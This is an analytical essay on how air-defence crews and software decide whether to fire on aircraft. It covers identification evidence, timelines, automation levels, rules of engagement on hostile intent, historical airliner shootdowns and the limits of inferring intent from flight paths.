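# Judging intent and collateral harm in air defence: the limits of AI in decisions to fire

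## How a decision to fire on an aircraft is made

Air defence means finding aircraft, missiles and drones in flight and stopping those that attack. Its weapons range from rapid-firing guns on warships, which reach a few kilometres, to missiles that intercept ballistic warheads above the atmosphere. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) cites a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute figure of 89 states that operate such systems.

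These weapons fly in the same airspace as airliners, air ambulances and the defenders' own aircraft. Before a kinetic engagement, meaning the use of a physical weapon against something in flight, defenders therefore make a series of judgments about what the object is and whether to fire. Computers have done parts of this work since the late 1950s. The American SAGE network of that period combined radar reports from around the continent and showed operators which defences could reach each intruder, according to *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), a paper from the Washington research institute CNAS.

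### One engagement, step by step

Suppose a warship's radar picks up something 300 kilometres away. It sends out radio pulses and times the echoes, and a single echo might come from an aircraft, from weather or from nothing of interest. *JP 3-01*, the US armed forces' joint doctrine on air and missile threats (the 2017 edition, since replaced), requires a program or an operator to evaluate the echoes before they count as a track, which is a running record of one object's position, height, speed and heading. All the tracks and their identity labels make up the air picture.

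Next, the crew or the software identifies the track, using a logic tree that sorts it as friendly, hostile, neutral or unknown. The doctrine accepts two kinds of identification. Positive identification relies on physical evidence about the object, such as a coded radio reply, a distinctive radar signature or a report from someone who has seen it. Procedural identification relies on whether the object follows the airspace rules on corridor, height and time, and an aircraft that does so is treated as friendly. An aircraft that breaks these rules and that nobody can positively identify may be labelled hostile, even if the only evidence is a wrong altitude and the lack of a coded radio reply.

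The crew then assesses the threat. Software uses speed and heading to calculate where the object will be in a minute, whether it can reach the ship or whatever the ship protects, and which of several tracks will arrive first. Operators check the result against their rules of engagement, the force's orders on when, where and against what it may fire. US commanders also have a standing right to defend their units against a hostile act or hostile intent, which roughly means a threat of imminent force. A weapons control status sets the default for everyone: "free" permits fire at anything not identified as friendly, "tight" only at what the crew has identified as hostile, and "hold" only in self-defence or on a direct order.

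Weapon assignment pairs the track with a particular launcher, gun or fighter. At this stage, the doctrine distinguishes commit authority, which lets a unit get ready, for example by sending a fighter to intercept, from engagement authority, which lets it fire. The decision to fire is separate even when one officer holds both. The level of command that holds engagement authority depends on the target. In the doctrine's example, the smallest short-range units may decide to fire on cruise missiles and drones, while the decision to fire on an enemy aircraft normally stays with a sector commander or someone higher.

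When time allows, crews check the result of a shot and fire again only if they must, which saves interceptors.

### What the evidence reports and what it leaves out

| Source | What it reports | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Radar | Position, speed and heading, often height; sometimes a signature that suggests the type | Who is aboard, who owns it, why it is there |
| Identification friend or foe (IFF) | A coded reply from a friendly aircraft to a radio query | Anything about an aircraft that does not reply, which remains unknown |
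| Civil transponder | A code assigned by air traffic control, and usually height | Proof that the code belongs to that aircraft |
| ADS-B | The aircraft's own broadcast of its identity, position and speed | Independent confirmation; a crew can switch it off and a forger can imitate it |
| Tactical data link | Tracks and labels from other ships, aircraft and ground units | Often, the grounds on which someone else chose the label |
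| Flight plan | The intended route and times | Delays, diversions and aircraft that filed no plan |
| Radio call | The crew's answer, if they hear the call and know that it is for them | The meaning of silence |

Most of these sources depend on the aircraft's cooperation. An attacker will not cooperate, but a harmless aircraft may also fail to respond because its transponder has failed or its crew is listening on another frequency. Small drones are even harder to identify, because many friendly ones carry no IFF and look the same as the enemy's. *JP 3-01* also cautions that differences in data-link equipment can leave units with different identity information about the same track.

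### How much time there is

The time available depends on the object's speed and how far away a radar first detects it. In *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Air and Missile Defense (AMD)*, a project at the US Naval Postgraduate School, Jones, Kress and colleagues (2020) divided the sequence into 17 steps and calculated the time for various pairs of threat and radar. A Chinese DF-17 hypersonic missile, first detected by a warship's radar at 310 kilometres, left 1.5 minutes. Their longest scenario, with a fast WZ-8 drone, left 58.7 minutes because the early-warning radar reaches more than 4,800 kilometres. A slow aircraft can leave almost as much time from much closer. Iran's Shahed-129 drone, at about 175 kilometres an hour, needs 58 minutes to cover the 170 kilometres they list as its range.

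The team gave each step an equal share of the total. Grouped by stage, the shares come to this:

| Stage | Steps | Fast missile | Slow case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the object and gather data | 4 | 21 seconds | 14 minutes |
| Classify, locate and validate the track | 5 | 26 seconds | 17 minutes |
| Check for own forces, rank targets, choose a weapon, issue orders | 5 | 26 seconds | 17 minutes |
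| Attack | 1 | 5 seconds | 3.5 minutes |
| Check the result and authorise another shot | 2 | 11 seconds | 7 minutes |

Nobody timed a crew to get these numbers, and splitting the time equally between the steps cannot be right for the attack itself. At 72 kilometres a minute, the speed the team gives for the US Navy's Standard Missile 2, an interceptor needs 25 seconds to reach a target 30 kilometres away. That leaves less time for the steps that require thought.

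Officers with recent experience describe having even less time to decide. In a 2024 CBS broadcast on the Houthi attacks in the Red Sea, transcribed by Rev as *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript*, the captain of the destroyer USS Mason said his ship detects an anti-ship ballistic missile when it is one to two minutes away, and he has 9 to 15 seconds to decide. The captain of the USS Carney gave a similar range, 9 to 20 seconds from start to finish, in Navy Times' *Inside the USS Carney's harrowing and unprecedented deployment*.

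An airliner flying at 900 kilometres an hour would take about 20 minutes to cross the same 310 kilometres. A crew that fears the airliner is really a bomber cannot use all of that time, because the doctrine is to destroy an aircraft carrying missiles before it can launch them. The crew has even less time if the aircraft has just taken off nearby or is flying below the radar's horizon.

### From manual to automatic

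Crews can hand more or fewer of these steps to software. Bode and Watts, who surveyed 28 air defence systems, describe two basic settings. In manual mode, an operator authorises each launch. In automatic mode, the system detects targets and fires on them within limits that people set beforehand, while an operator watches and can abort. In a middle arrangement, a program picks the target and waits for an operator's approval. Bode and Watts argue that at machine speed, the operator in practice has only a brief chance to object.

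Aegis, the US Navy's system for linking a ship's radar, computers and missiles, and Patriot, the US Army's mobile missile system, both have an automatic mode. CNAS says this mode is for large raids that would overwhelm human operators. Both systems can return quickly to human control, which matters most when friendly aircraft are nearby. Automatic identification is separate from automatic firing. *JP 3-01* says that automatic identification is fast in a crowded sky, but that errors could lead to friendly fire, attacks on civilians or accidental protection for the enemy. A weapon on an automatic setting is not always ready to fire. According to an undated US Navy training slide, *Weapon Posture 1*, the command may allow automatic tracking and engagement, but operators must still take some actions before anything can launch.

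Close-in guns are the most automated. The Phalanx, a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun, automatically detects, evaluates, tracks and engages a missile, then assesses the kill, according to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* fact file. Style Magazine's *US warship had close call with Houthi missile in Red Sea*, citing a CNN report, describes how a Phalanx stopped a Houthi cruise missile within a mile of the destroyer USS Gravely in early 2024. Earlier intercepts had been at eight miles or more. Very few harmless objects fly at a warship the way a missile does, so a few rules about speed and direction can be enough to identify a threat. Even so, a later version has control stations that let operators look at a target before the gun engages it, according to RTX's *Last line of defense*.

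An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. US policy does not forbid such weapons. The U.S. Department of Defense requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that this does not require a human in the loop.

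Software already performs, somewhere, every step from detection to kill assessment. To decide which steps it should perform, Jones and colleagues scored each of their 17 steps for the likelihood and consequence of an error. They then assigned each a level of automation from 1, where a person does everything, to 10, where the computer acts alone. Detection and track updates got 10. Classifying a target got 7, where the software decides and then informs the operator. Ranking targets got 5, and choosing how to attack got 3, where the software only offers options. The scores are the team's own estimates. With those settings, the defence was too slow for an attack that allowed 9.72 minutes, and the team concluded that a defender would probably have to accept more risk.

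### Three kinds of software

In air defence, "AI" covers programs that work in different ways. The oldest follow fixed rules. In some, an engineer specifies the label for a track with a certain speed and heading and no IFF reply. Others compare a signature with a library of approved targets and, as CNAS describes, do not attack if they find no match. Anyone can trace why such a program gave its answer, but it gives no answer, or the wrong one, in a case its writers did not foresee.

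A trained classifier learns its rules from examples. Engineers give it thousands of labelled images or radar returns, and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its labels match the engineers' labels. It can then identify a drone in a camera image without anyone having written down what a drone looks like. How far to trust it depends on whether the new images or radar returns resemble the examples. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Methods for Use in Kill Chain Functions* (Burns, Collier and colleagues, 2021) uses the terms "handcrafted knowledge" and "statistical learning" to distinguish rules written by people from those learned from examples.

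General-purpose language models, the technology behind chatbots, learn from vast amounts of text and can respond to almost any question put in words. In principle, one could process a flight plan, a radio transcript and the rules of engagement together, which neither a rule table nor an image classifier can do. However, its answer would be fluent prose rather than a measured probability.

### AI in air defence in 2025 and 2026

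Much of the new software is used first in Ukraine, which long-range drones attack nightly. In February 2025, Miroshnychenko's *Ukraine developing software for automatic interception of Shahed drones by FPV UAVs* described Sky Hunter, a program that tracks targets from radar data, calculates a path for an interceptor drone and guides it to the target on command. Sky Hunter had by then passed a test on a training ground. A system announced in 2026 has passed combat tests in the Kharkiv region, according to Ukraine's defence minister, cited in Gândul's *Ucraina pregătește introducerea dronelor interceptoare autonome împotriva Shahed-urilor rusești*. The operator watches targets on a screen, selects one and orders the attack. The interceptor then works out its own path, identifies the drone and locks on. Soha's *Ukraine phát triển hệ thống chống UAV tự động* reports that up to 95 per cent of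 the process is automated and that the operator still finds and confirms the target.

In a test in late September 2026, the Dutch company Intelic's Nexus software combined data from several radars, sensors and cameras to label an object as an enemy attack, and a reconnaissance drone then confirmed the label by image recognition. A person ordered the launch. The company's chief executive said the process could be fully autonomous, according to Military Times' *Dutch firm uses AI to help drone systems ‘talk’ on Ukraine’s battlefield* (2026), and Ukrainian forces are now receiving the software. Automation mainly saves time. An Intelic engineer quoted in LB.ua's *Нідерландська Intelic випробувала ШІ-систему перехоплення дронів і впроваджує її в Україні* (2026) said human communication can take several minutes between the detection of a drone and the attempt to shoot it down.

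These reports describe data fusion, image recognition and guidance. None describes a language model anywhere in the firing sequence.

### Purpose and consequence

The U.S. Air Force's *Counterair Operations* divides identification for combat into three levels: whether the object is friend, foe or neutral, what type it is, and what it intends. Sensors and classifiers give direct evidence of type. Knowing that an object is a Shahed attack drone nearly settles its intent too, since hardly anyone flies one for another reason, which helps explain why automation has moved so fast over Ukraine. Knowing the type of a jet that is off its route says much less about its intent. Yet Jones and colleagues give intent no step of its own in their list of 17, and include it in an early step, "identifies emerging target", which covers detections that begin to form a pattern or to "demonstrate ill-intent".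 They rated that step low-risk and assigned it entirely to the computer.

The 17 steps cover the effects of firing even less. One checks for the defender's own forces nearby, but none is specifically for an airliner beyond the target or the people underneath it. Under *JP 3-01*, planners should consider falling debris and how built-up the ground is. For missile defence, they should also presume that letting the missile through will probably do more damage than the debris. That is reasonable for a ballistic missile heading for a city, but it gives a crew little help with a single unidentified aircraft over a town. In that case, the right decision depends on what whoever controls the aircraft intends to do and on what the shot will do to everyone else.

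## What must be judged: identity, capability, intent and hostile act

Operators may call an aircraft a threat because it belongs to the enemy, because it carries missiles, because its pilot intends to attack, or because it is already attacking. Each of these is a separate judgment that needs its own evidence.

### Four judgments

Identity covers an object's type, its operator and whether it is civil or military. Capability is the harm the object could do from where it is now, which depends on its weapons, fuel, speed and distance. Intent is what the person in control of it means to do, so anyone judging intent must also judge who is in control. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force that is already under way.

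Answering one of these questions does not answer the next. In September 1976 the Soviet pilot Viktor Belenko flew a MiG-25 fighter to Japan, staying low to avoid radar, and landed at Hakodate. A Japanese controller who had correctly identified the aircraft would have had good reason to expect an attack, but Belenko was defecting. Identity does not settle capability either. A fighter on its way home may have used all its missiles, while an unarmed airliner can destroy a building if hijackers fly it into one. An armed patrol aircraft could attack any ship within range, but on almost every flight it attacks none. Even a pilot who means to attack may turn back before committing a hostile act.

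An object can also be dangerous when no one intends harm. In March 2022 India accidentally launched a BrahMos cruise missile, which crashed in Pakistan. A Pakistani crew would have been right to intercept it if they could, because a missile heading for a town does the same damage whether or not anyone meant to launch it. A defender can therefore often decide whether to fire at a missile without judging intent. Intent matters more with a crewed aircraft, because the people aboard can still decide what it will do.

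### Hostile act and hostile intent in the US rules

The US standing rules of engagement, the baseline that commanders adapt to each mission, define two of these concepts for American forces. The Joint Chiefs of Staff first issued the rules in 1994 and last updated them in 2005, according to Just Security's *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth’s War with the Rules of Engagement*. *Hegseth’s 'Stupid Rules of Engagement' Line and What ROE Actually Do* (2026) still treats the 2005 version as the main reference.

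A partly redacted document released by the Department of Defense (2023) defines a hostile act as an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or other people and property it has designated for protection. Force that directly obstructs the forces' mission also counts. Hostile intent is "the threat of imminent use of force" against the same people and things. Commanders have both a right and an obligation to defend their units against either, so they may fire first.

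In one large exception, US forces may engage an enemy force without observing a hostile act or hostile intent once the proper authority has declared that force hostile. In a war between two air forces, correctly identifying an enemy bomber can therefore be enough to permit an attack, and intent matters mainly for aircraft outside the declared force.

For aircraft outside a declared enemy force, much depends on the meaning of "imminent". Under the rules, the word has no fixed number of minutes and "does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous". Whoever makes the judgment, at any level of command, must assess all the facts and circumstances known at the time. A section on counterdrug missions has a tighter definition, under which all available facts must indicate that the activity or hostile action is about to occur. An aircraft 20 minutes from a ship might meet the general definition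 but not this one.

The general test depends on what was known at the time, so a commander can apply it properly and still be wrong about the aircraft. If software has labelled the track hostile, that label is part of what the commander knows. A software error could therefore help to justify a shot at a harmless aircraft.

Under the rules, commanders must use their best judgment to identify hostile intent, drawing on intelligence, the political and military situation and the technology involved, because "no list of actions will, in all cases, define hostile intent". The rules do contain a list of indicators for aircraft, but the department blacked it out, leaving only the reasons for doubt readable. Before firing in self-defence at something in the air, commanders should consider whether it is a civilian aircraft, whether its crew is lost, in distress or defecting, whether hijackers control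 it, and whether it is derelict, with nobody flying it. When feasible, a fighter pilot should visually inspect an unidentified object, taking care not to startle anyone aboard.

Individual missions have further rules. Mark Martins, a retired general and military lawyer quoted by Just Security, wrote that as many as nine lower levels of command may expand on the standing rules. A program based only on the 2005 wording would therefore lack the orders in force on a particular ship.

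### A state of mind or a pattern of conduct

Intent ordinarily means a state of mind, but rules of engagement may define hostile intent as a pattern of conduct. The definition determines what a machine would have to detect. A program can look for conduct such as a closing course, a targeting radar locked on to the ship or a refusal to turn away. But if intent is a state of mind, these observations are only clues to it, because no sensor records it.

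The wording of the US rules favours judging intent by conduct. The definition refers to a threat, without mentioning what a pilot wants, and commanders may respond to hostile intent that someone has "demonstrated". A practical argument for this approach is that crews can act only on what they observe. If they had to be sure of a stranger's thoughts, they could seldom defend themselves before the first missile was in the air. It is also easier for investigators to establish afterwards what an aircraft did than what its pilot was thinking.

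US policy on drones at home has moved further towards judging conduct. Under guidance signed in December 2025, unauthorised surveillance of a protected site counts as a threat, according to *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland*, a fact sheet from the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense). The department also described unauthorised drone flights as a surveillance threat even before they cross a base's perimeter. On this view, a commander need not find out whether the operator is a spy or a hobbyist. But the department gave commanders no closed list of criteria, and they must still judge the "totality of circumstances".

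The best argument that hostile intent is a state of mind comes from the reasons for doubt given in the standing rules. A lost crew, a defector and an attacker can all fly the same path. Commanders have to consider whether the crew knew where it was, which would not matter if the path alone amounted to hostile intent.

Definitions also vary between allies. In *When Looks Could Kill*, Gaston (2017) used more than 75 interviews with soldiers, military lawyers and observers to compare how American, British, French and German forces used these terms in Afghanistan. American forces treated hostile intent as behaviour that triggered their right of self-defence. Most of the European forces defined it as an intent to commit a hostile act, and a NATO definition refers to an "intention to inflict damage".

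Gaston's examples are from ground operations, but they show how a judgment based on conduct can go wrong. American soldiers shot a man crossing a river with a yellow plastic can because insurgents made bombs in such cans. He had no weapon or bomb-making materials. At a checkpoint, soldiers fired on a speeding car taking a pregnant woman to hospital. In both cases the soldiers saw the conduct correctly but misjudged its purpose. However, a British soldier told Gaston that narrower rules created "a much higher risk of guys going home in bodybags".

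A definition that refers to intent is not always narrower in practice. British rules in Afghanistan allowed troops, when authorised, to attack someone who showed hostile intent "not constituting an imminent attack". The US definition of hostile intent, by contrast, centres on imminence. If an American ship and a British ship shared a track labelled "hostile intent", their crews could interpret the label differently.

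Neither reading quite fits the American definition. Calling an aircraft an imminent threat means predicting that it will soon attack unless stopped. The aircraft's conduct and anything known about its pilot's purpose are both evidence for that prediction. Software that applied the definition would therefore have to forecast what the aircraft will do, using facts that nobody can list in advance.

This affects how engineers would train such software. If they label past tracks by whether a commander found hostile intent, the program learns to predict commanders' judgements. Labels recording whether the aircraft went on to attack are closer to what a defender needs to know. But if an aircraft was shot down before it attacked, nobody can observe what it would have done.

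### Airliners that strayed

On 21 February 1973 a Libyan Arab Airlines Boeing 727 bound for Cairo missed the city and flew on over the Sinai peninsula, which Israel then occupied. The co-pilot told Cairo that he was ten miles out and ready to descend, but the aircraft was 105 miles away and two Israeli Phantom fighters were closing in, according to MiGFlug's *Libyan Arab Airlines Flight 114* (2026).

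The Phantom pilots were close enough to exchange hand signals with the crew and knew they were looking at an airliner, so their error was unlike that of the US warship that shot down Iran Air 655 in 1988 after mistaking it for a fighter. *ICAO Report Completely Exonerates Israel on Downing of Libyan Plane*, by the Jewish Telegraphic Agency, summarises the findings of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for civil aviation. The Israelis repeatedly pointed to an airfield, and the co-pilot indicated he wanted to fly straight ahead. Both airline pilots saw the tracer that the Israelis fired in front of them. The Israelis then hit the wing tip and finally the wing root. The captain crashed while trying to land in the desert, and 108 people died.

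Israel's air force commander, Mordechai Hod, told reporters in a statement filmed by Reuters (1973) that the shot at the wing tip was meant to make sure the crew understood how serious the order was. Each step in this escalation rested on the assumption that the crew understood the order and was choosing to disobey. But the crew took the Phantoms for Egyptian MiGs and was still discussing a landing with Cairo. According to JTA's *Libyan Plane Pilot Apparently Tried to Head Back to Egyptian Territory* (1973), the captain was apparently trying to get back to Egyptian territory, as either a lost crew or an escaping spy would.

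The Israelis knew the aircraft's identity and knew that any airliner can do great damage in a deliberate crash, but they guessed its intent. The deciding fact was where the crew believed they were, and anyone who heard their conversation with Cairo and could connect it with the aircraft over Sinai would have known that. Refusing an order is weak evidence of intent if the crew has not understood who is giving it. An aircraft that is flying away would also be hard to call an imminent threat under the present US definition. ICAO's governing council voted 27 to 0 that Israel had "no justification" (JTA, *ICAO Governing Council Votes 27-0 to Condemn Israel for Libyan Airliner Tragedy*), although the investigators had largely confirmed Israel's account of the warnings.

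Korean Air Lines 902, a Boeing 707 flying from Paris to Seoul by way of Alaska, turned the wrong way over the Arctic in April 1978 and entered Soviet airspace near Murmansk. According to accounts based on US radio intercepts, the Soviet fighter pilot told his controllers that it was a civil airliner, and they ordered him to fire anyway. The missile tore off part of a wing and two passengers died. The captain landed the aircraft on a frozen lake, and the other 107 people on board survived. The fighter pilot had identified the aircraft by sight, but his commanders still had to guess why an airliner was there, which they could have learned by radioing the crew about its position.

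Five years later Soviet commanders were also unsure what the aircraft was. Korean Air Lines 007, a Boeing 747, drifted off its route from Alaska to Seoul on 1 September 1983 because its autopilot was holding a compass heading instead of following the planned course. It crossed Kamchatka and then Sakhalin. An American RC-135 reconnaissance aircraft had been flying off Kamchatka that night, and Soviet commanders took the airliner for another RC-135. A Soviet fighter pilot fired warning bursts from his cannon, but the shells had no tracer and the airliner's crew probably never saw them. The airliner then climbed, with permission from Tokyo, and slowed, which looked to the Soviet side like evasion. The fighter pilot fired two missiles, and all 269 people aboard the airliner died.

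A call on the international emergency frequency, or a check with the controllers in Tokyo, could have settled the aircraft's identity. But even if it had been an RC-135, as the commanders believed, identifying it would not have shown that an attack was imminent, because the RC-135 gathers intelligence and carries no weapons. Soviet border law set a lower standard, allowing force against an intruder that other means had failed to stop.

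### The protection of civil aircraft

After that shootdown, ICAO's member states agreed in May 1984 to add Article 3 bis to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation. The amendment came into force in 1998. ICAO's *Protocol relating to an amendment to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* bars states from firing on civil aircraft in flight and from endangering the people aboard when intercepting them. A state may order a civil aircraft to land if it enters without permission, or if there are reasonable grounds to think someone is using it for a purpose at odds with the treaty's aims, but the state may not fire on it for trespass or suspected spying.

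The article does not change states' rights under the UN Charter, including the right to self-defence against an armed attack. Lawyers therefore disagree about whether the ban has any exceptions, the most obvious being an airliner used as a weapon. In 2026 ICAO reaffirmed the ban and warned that civil aircraft face a growing risk of becoming targets or flying into crossfire.

In one respect, this rule is simpler for a machine to apply than a test of hostile intent, because if the aircraft is civil, the answer is almost always not to fire. But recognising a Boeing 747 does not prove that it is civil, because the Chicago Convention treats any aircraft in military, customs or police service as a state aircraft, whatever its type. The possible exception for self-defence would also require a judgement of intent, in the case where an error would kill the most people.

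### An aircraft with nobody in control

Helios Airways 522 took off from Larnaca for Athens on 14 August 2005 with its cabin pressure control on the wrong setting. As the Boeing 737 climbed, the pilots lost consciousness from lack of oxygen. The autopilot flew the plane to Athens and kept it circling there. Controllers knew the airline, the flight and its destination, but nobody aboard answered the radio.

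From the ground, a hijacking and a disabled crew looked much the same. Two Greek F-16s reached the airliner about two hours after the last radio contact, and their pilots saw an empty captain's seat and someone slumped in the co-pilot's. Radar could not have shown this. It largely settled the question of intent, because nobody capable of intent was in control of the aircraft. The pilots later saw a man enter the cockpit. He was a flight attendant, and he could not save the aircraft, which ran out of fuel and crashed into hills outside Athens, killing all 121 people aboard.

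Helios 522 involved no hostile intent or hostile act, but the airliner could still have killed people on the ground. The US rules therefore refer commanders to separate guidance on derelict aircraft. A program that correctly classified the flight as "no hostile intent" would still have left open whether anyone should do something about an airliner that was about to run out of fuel near a capital city.

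### The hijacked airliner

When an airliner is hijacked, air defenders may know which aircraft it is, where it took off and what it could destroy, but not what the hijackers intend to do with it. Germany tried to legislate for this after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Its Aviation Security Act of 2005 required the armed forces first to monitor a suspicious aircraft and try to warn and redirect it. They could then force it away, force it to land, threaten force or fire warning shots. If these measures failed, the defence minister or a deputy could order them to shoot it down, but only if the circumstances required the assumption that someone would use it to kill people and there was no other way to stop it.

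The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* struck down the power to shoot on two grounds. The court held that the constitution did not let the federal government use military weapons for this purpose, and that killing innocent passengers to save people on the ground would treat the passengers as mere objects, violating their right to life and human dignity.

The judges also considered how little a minister would know. The pilots' association Vereinigung Cockpit told them that interceptors can get only so close to a suspicious aircraft, and that judgments about the hijackers' motives would generally remain "speculative until the end". The association feared that a minister would give the order too early. The cabin crew union UFO said that messages would have to pass from the cabin to the cockpit and then to the ground, and that any link in this chain could fail while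 the situation changed within seconds. The judges found no reason to think these assessments unrealistic.

Supporters of the law argued that the passengers were doomed anyway. The judges answered that a person's dignity does not depend on how long they have left to live, and that nobody could usually be sure the passengers were doomed. A harder objection is that the state must also protect the people in the building. The judges accepted that duty but held that the state may fulfil it only by constitutional means. Uncertainty counted against the law but was not the main reason they struck it down, so a perfect intent detector would remove the doubt about the hijackers without changing the passengers' rights. The ruling concerns action outside a state of war, and the judges did not decide whether a minister who gave such an order anyway would be guilty of a crime.

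They took a different view of an unmanned aircraft, or one carrying only attackers. Shooting it down could be compatible with the right to life, although the provision was still void because the federation lacked the power to enact it. They also thought uncertainty mattered less here, because people who have no plan to attack can easily show it by turning away or landing. But pilots can do that only if they are awake, notice the fighters and understand them. A lone pilot who had passed out, as the Helios crew did, would show no sign of cooperation and would look from outside like an attacker ignoring every warning.

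The judgment also recounts a case in which the two readings of hostile intent lead to different conclusions. On 5 January 2003 an armed man hijacked a small aircraft, circled over Frankfurt's banking district and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank unless he could make a telephone call to the United States. Judged by his conduct, he had clearly demonstrated hostile intent, since he had announced the threat himself. The police evacuated the city centre while a helicopter and two fighters watched him. After about half an hour it became clear that he was confused and acting alone. The authorities met his demands, and he landed and did not resist arrest.

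## Why one flight path fits many intentions

The man who hijacked the aircraft over Frankfurt announced his threat. Most aircraft give a defender much less: a track, perhaps a transponder code, and a short reply or none on the radio. Evidence underdetermines a conclusion when it fits several incompatible ones about equally well, and one argument against automated intent recognition is that a flight path underdetermines the purpose of the flight. The argument has four premises:

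1. Sensors record movement and signals, not purpose.
2. Aircraft with different purposes can fly the same path for most of a flight.
3. Their paths often part too late for a defender to use the difference.
4. An attacker can choose to look harmless.

If all four premises are true, a better program will not reliably identify attackers from their tracks in time, because the tracks do not contain the necessary information. A person looking at the same screen would have the same problem. But the argument needs all four premises, and there is a serious objection to each.

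### Movement as a clue to purpose

Researchers have argued that movement alone cannot show intention, because a man in a white coat holding a scalpel to someone's chest may be about to operate or to commit murder. Cavallo, Koul and colleagues (2016) tested this idea in *Decoding intentions from movement kinematics*. They filmed 17 people reaching for a bottle, either to drink from it or to pour from it, and measured 16 features of each reach, such as the height of the wrist. Although the recordings ended when the hand closed on the bottle, a statistical classifier picked the right purpose 92.3 per cent of the time when tested on movements left out of its training.

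So purpose can show in movement, because people prepare for what they will do next. Pilots prepare too, and some attacks require a particular height or speed. But the classifier only had to choose between two purposes, both assigned by the experimenters. Human viewers did much worse than the classifier, scoring slightly better than chance on the 100 most typical clips and no better than chance on the full set of 256. Rutkowska, Meyer and Hunnius (2021), in *Adults Do Not Distinguish Action Intentions Based on Movement Kinematics*, showed people similar movements in more natural scenes and found only weak evidence that they could identify the intention.

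The experiment also worked because drinking and pouring require slightly different reaches. Radar's ability to pick up similar signs of intent depends on whether an attack requires the pilot to fly differently from other pilots, and on how early the difference appears.

### Different purposes, same path

*An Intent Modeling and Inference Framework* (Kaza, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) defines a drone's intent as a pattern of places it must pass through and a way of moving between them. Its simplest example has a protected site with four regions around it and four possible intents: attack, surveillance, a criminal drop-off and harmless flight. A drone that has flown from the first region to the second fits all four intents. Only its next move, or some difference in speed and turning, can distinguish them.

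Even recognising a manoeuvre perfectly may leave its purpose open. In *Behaviour Recognition with Kinodynamic Planning Over Continuous Domains*, researchers in Australia simulated two aircraft and had a program identify which of five manoeuvres one of them was flying. The right manoeuvre was always among those the program named, a true positive rate of 100 per cent, and the team separately counted the cases in which it was the only one named. One of the five was the stern conversion, in which a pilot circles round to get behind another aircraft. Pilots do this to attack, but also to refuel, to fly in formation or to read the markings on an aircraft that does not answer, so the pilot in front could not know the reason from the manoeuvre alone.

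A defender can still rule out many plans early, because real aircraft leave known airfields, follow airways and have a limited number of sensible destinations. How much this helps depends on the geography.

### An aircraft turns towards a ship

Suppose a warship is 70 nautical miles from an airfield used by both airliners and an air force. An airway runs from the airfield towards the ship and bends away 15 miles short of it. An aircraft takes off, turns towards the ship and settles at 450 knots, or 7.5 miles a minute.

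The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the aircraft is attacking than if it is not. A ratio above 1 makes an attack more likely, and a ratio below 1 makes it less likely. The crew can multiply the ratios as evidence comes in, as long as each new probability takes the earlier evidence into account. The probabilities here are invented to show the arithmetic.

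| Distance and time left | New evidence | Plans that still fit | Probability if attacking | Probability if not | Running ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 miles, 8 minutes | It turned towards the ship | Airline or cargo flight; military transport; training; patrol aircraft or fighter coming to look at the ship; lost crew; attack | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 |
| 30 miles, 4 minutes | It has held its course and not answered two radio calls | Airline or cargo flight on another frequency; patrol aircraft or fighter; lost crew; attack | 0.8 | 0.4 | 6 |
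| 10 miles, 80 seconds | *Either* it turned at the bend | Airline or cargo flight; an attack delayed or abandoned | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.33 |
| 10 miles, 80 seconds | *Or* it flew straight on | Patrol aircraft or fighter making a close pass; airliner taking an approved short cut; lost crew or wrongly set autopilot; attack | 0.95 | 0.1 | 57 |

In the six minutes between 60 miles and the bend, the aircraft's path adds almost no evidence of its intent. The ratio doubles only because the aircraft stays silent on the radio. At the bend, the ratio becomes 1/3 if the aircraft turns and 57 if it does not. By then the aircraft is two minutes from the ship, and an attacker with anti-ship missiles could already have launched them. Even a ratio of 57 does not by itself make an attack probable, because the probability also depends on the base rate, the share of such aircraft that are attackers.

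The least reliable figure is the 0.1, because "not attacking" covers every harmless plan. Suppose a quarter of the harmless aircraft still on this course at 30 miles are fighters or patrol aircraft coming to look at the ship, and all of these fly straight on. The other three quarters still do so one time in ten. The probability that a harmless aircraft flies straight on is then 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.1, or about 0.33. The final ratio falls from 57 to about 18, although the aircraft has done nothing different. Two crews with the same radar but different experience of the local air force could reasonably disagree this much.

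Defenders can sometimes make the paths diverge earlier. Researchers measure the problem by worst-case distinctiveness, which *Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents using Machine Learning* (2024) defines as the largest number of steps an agent can take before revealing its goal. In a small example in *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* (2024), an agent can make four moves before anyone can tell where it is going, and changing the layout reduces that number. Here, the equivalent is the 55 miles from the airfield to the bend. If the airway turned away from the ship at 40 miles instead of 15, an airliner that followed it would reveal its plan while still more than five minutes from the ship. The ship could also stay further from the airway.

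This is a good answer to the claim that the evidence must come late, at least where the defender controls the airspace, but a warship off another country's coast does not control it. A new airway also wouldn't help distinguish a fighter that has come to look at the ship from one that has come to attack it, because their paths may be the same until the attacker fires.

### Inverse planning

The probabilities in the example came from guesses about how airliners and attackers fly. Inverse planning is a way to calculate them. An ordinary route planner takes a goal and works out a path, while inverse planning takes a path and asks which goal would make it sensible. For each goal on a list, the program works out what a good path would look like and how much worse the observed path is, in time or fuel. It then applies Bayes' rule:

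P(goal | path) ∝ P(path | goal) × P(goal)

The last term is how probable the goal was before anyone saw the path. The middle term needs a model of how people choose their actions. A common one, used in *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023), makes an action less probable the more it adds to the cost of reaching the goal:

P(action | goal) ∝ exp(−β × cost)

The agent chooses at random when β, the "rationality parameter", is zero, and nearly always takes the most efficient action when β is large.

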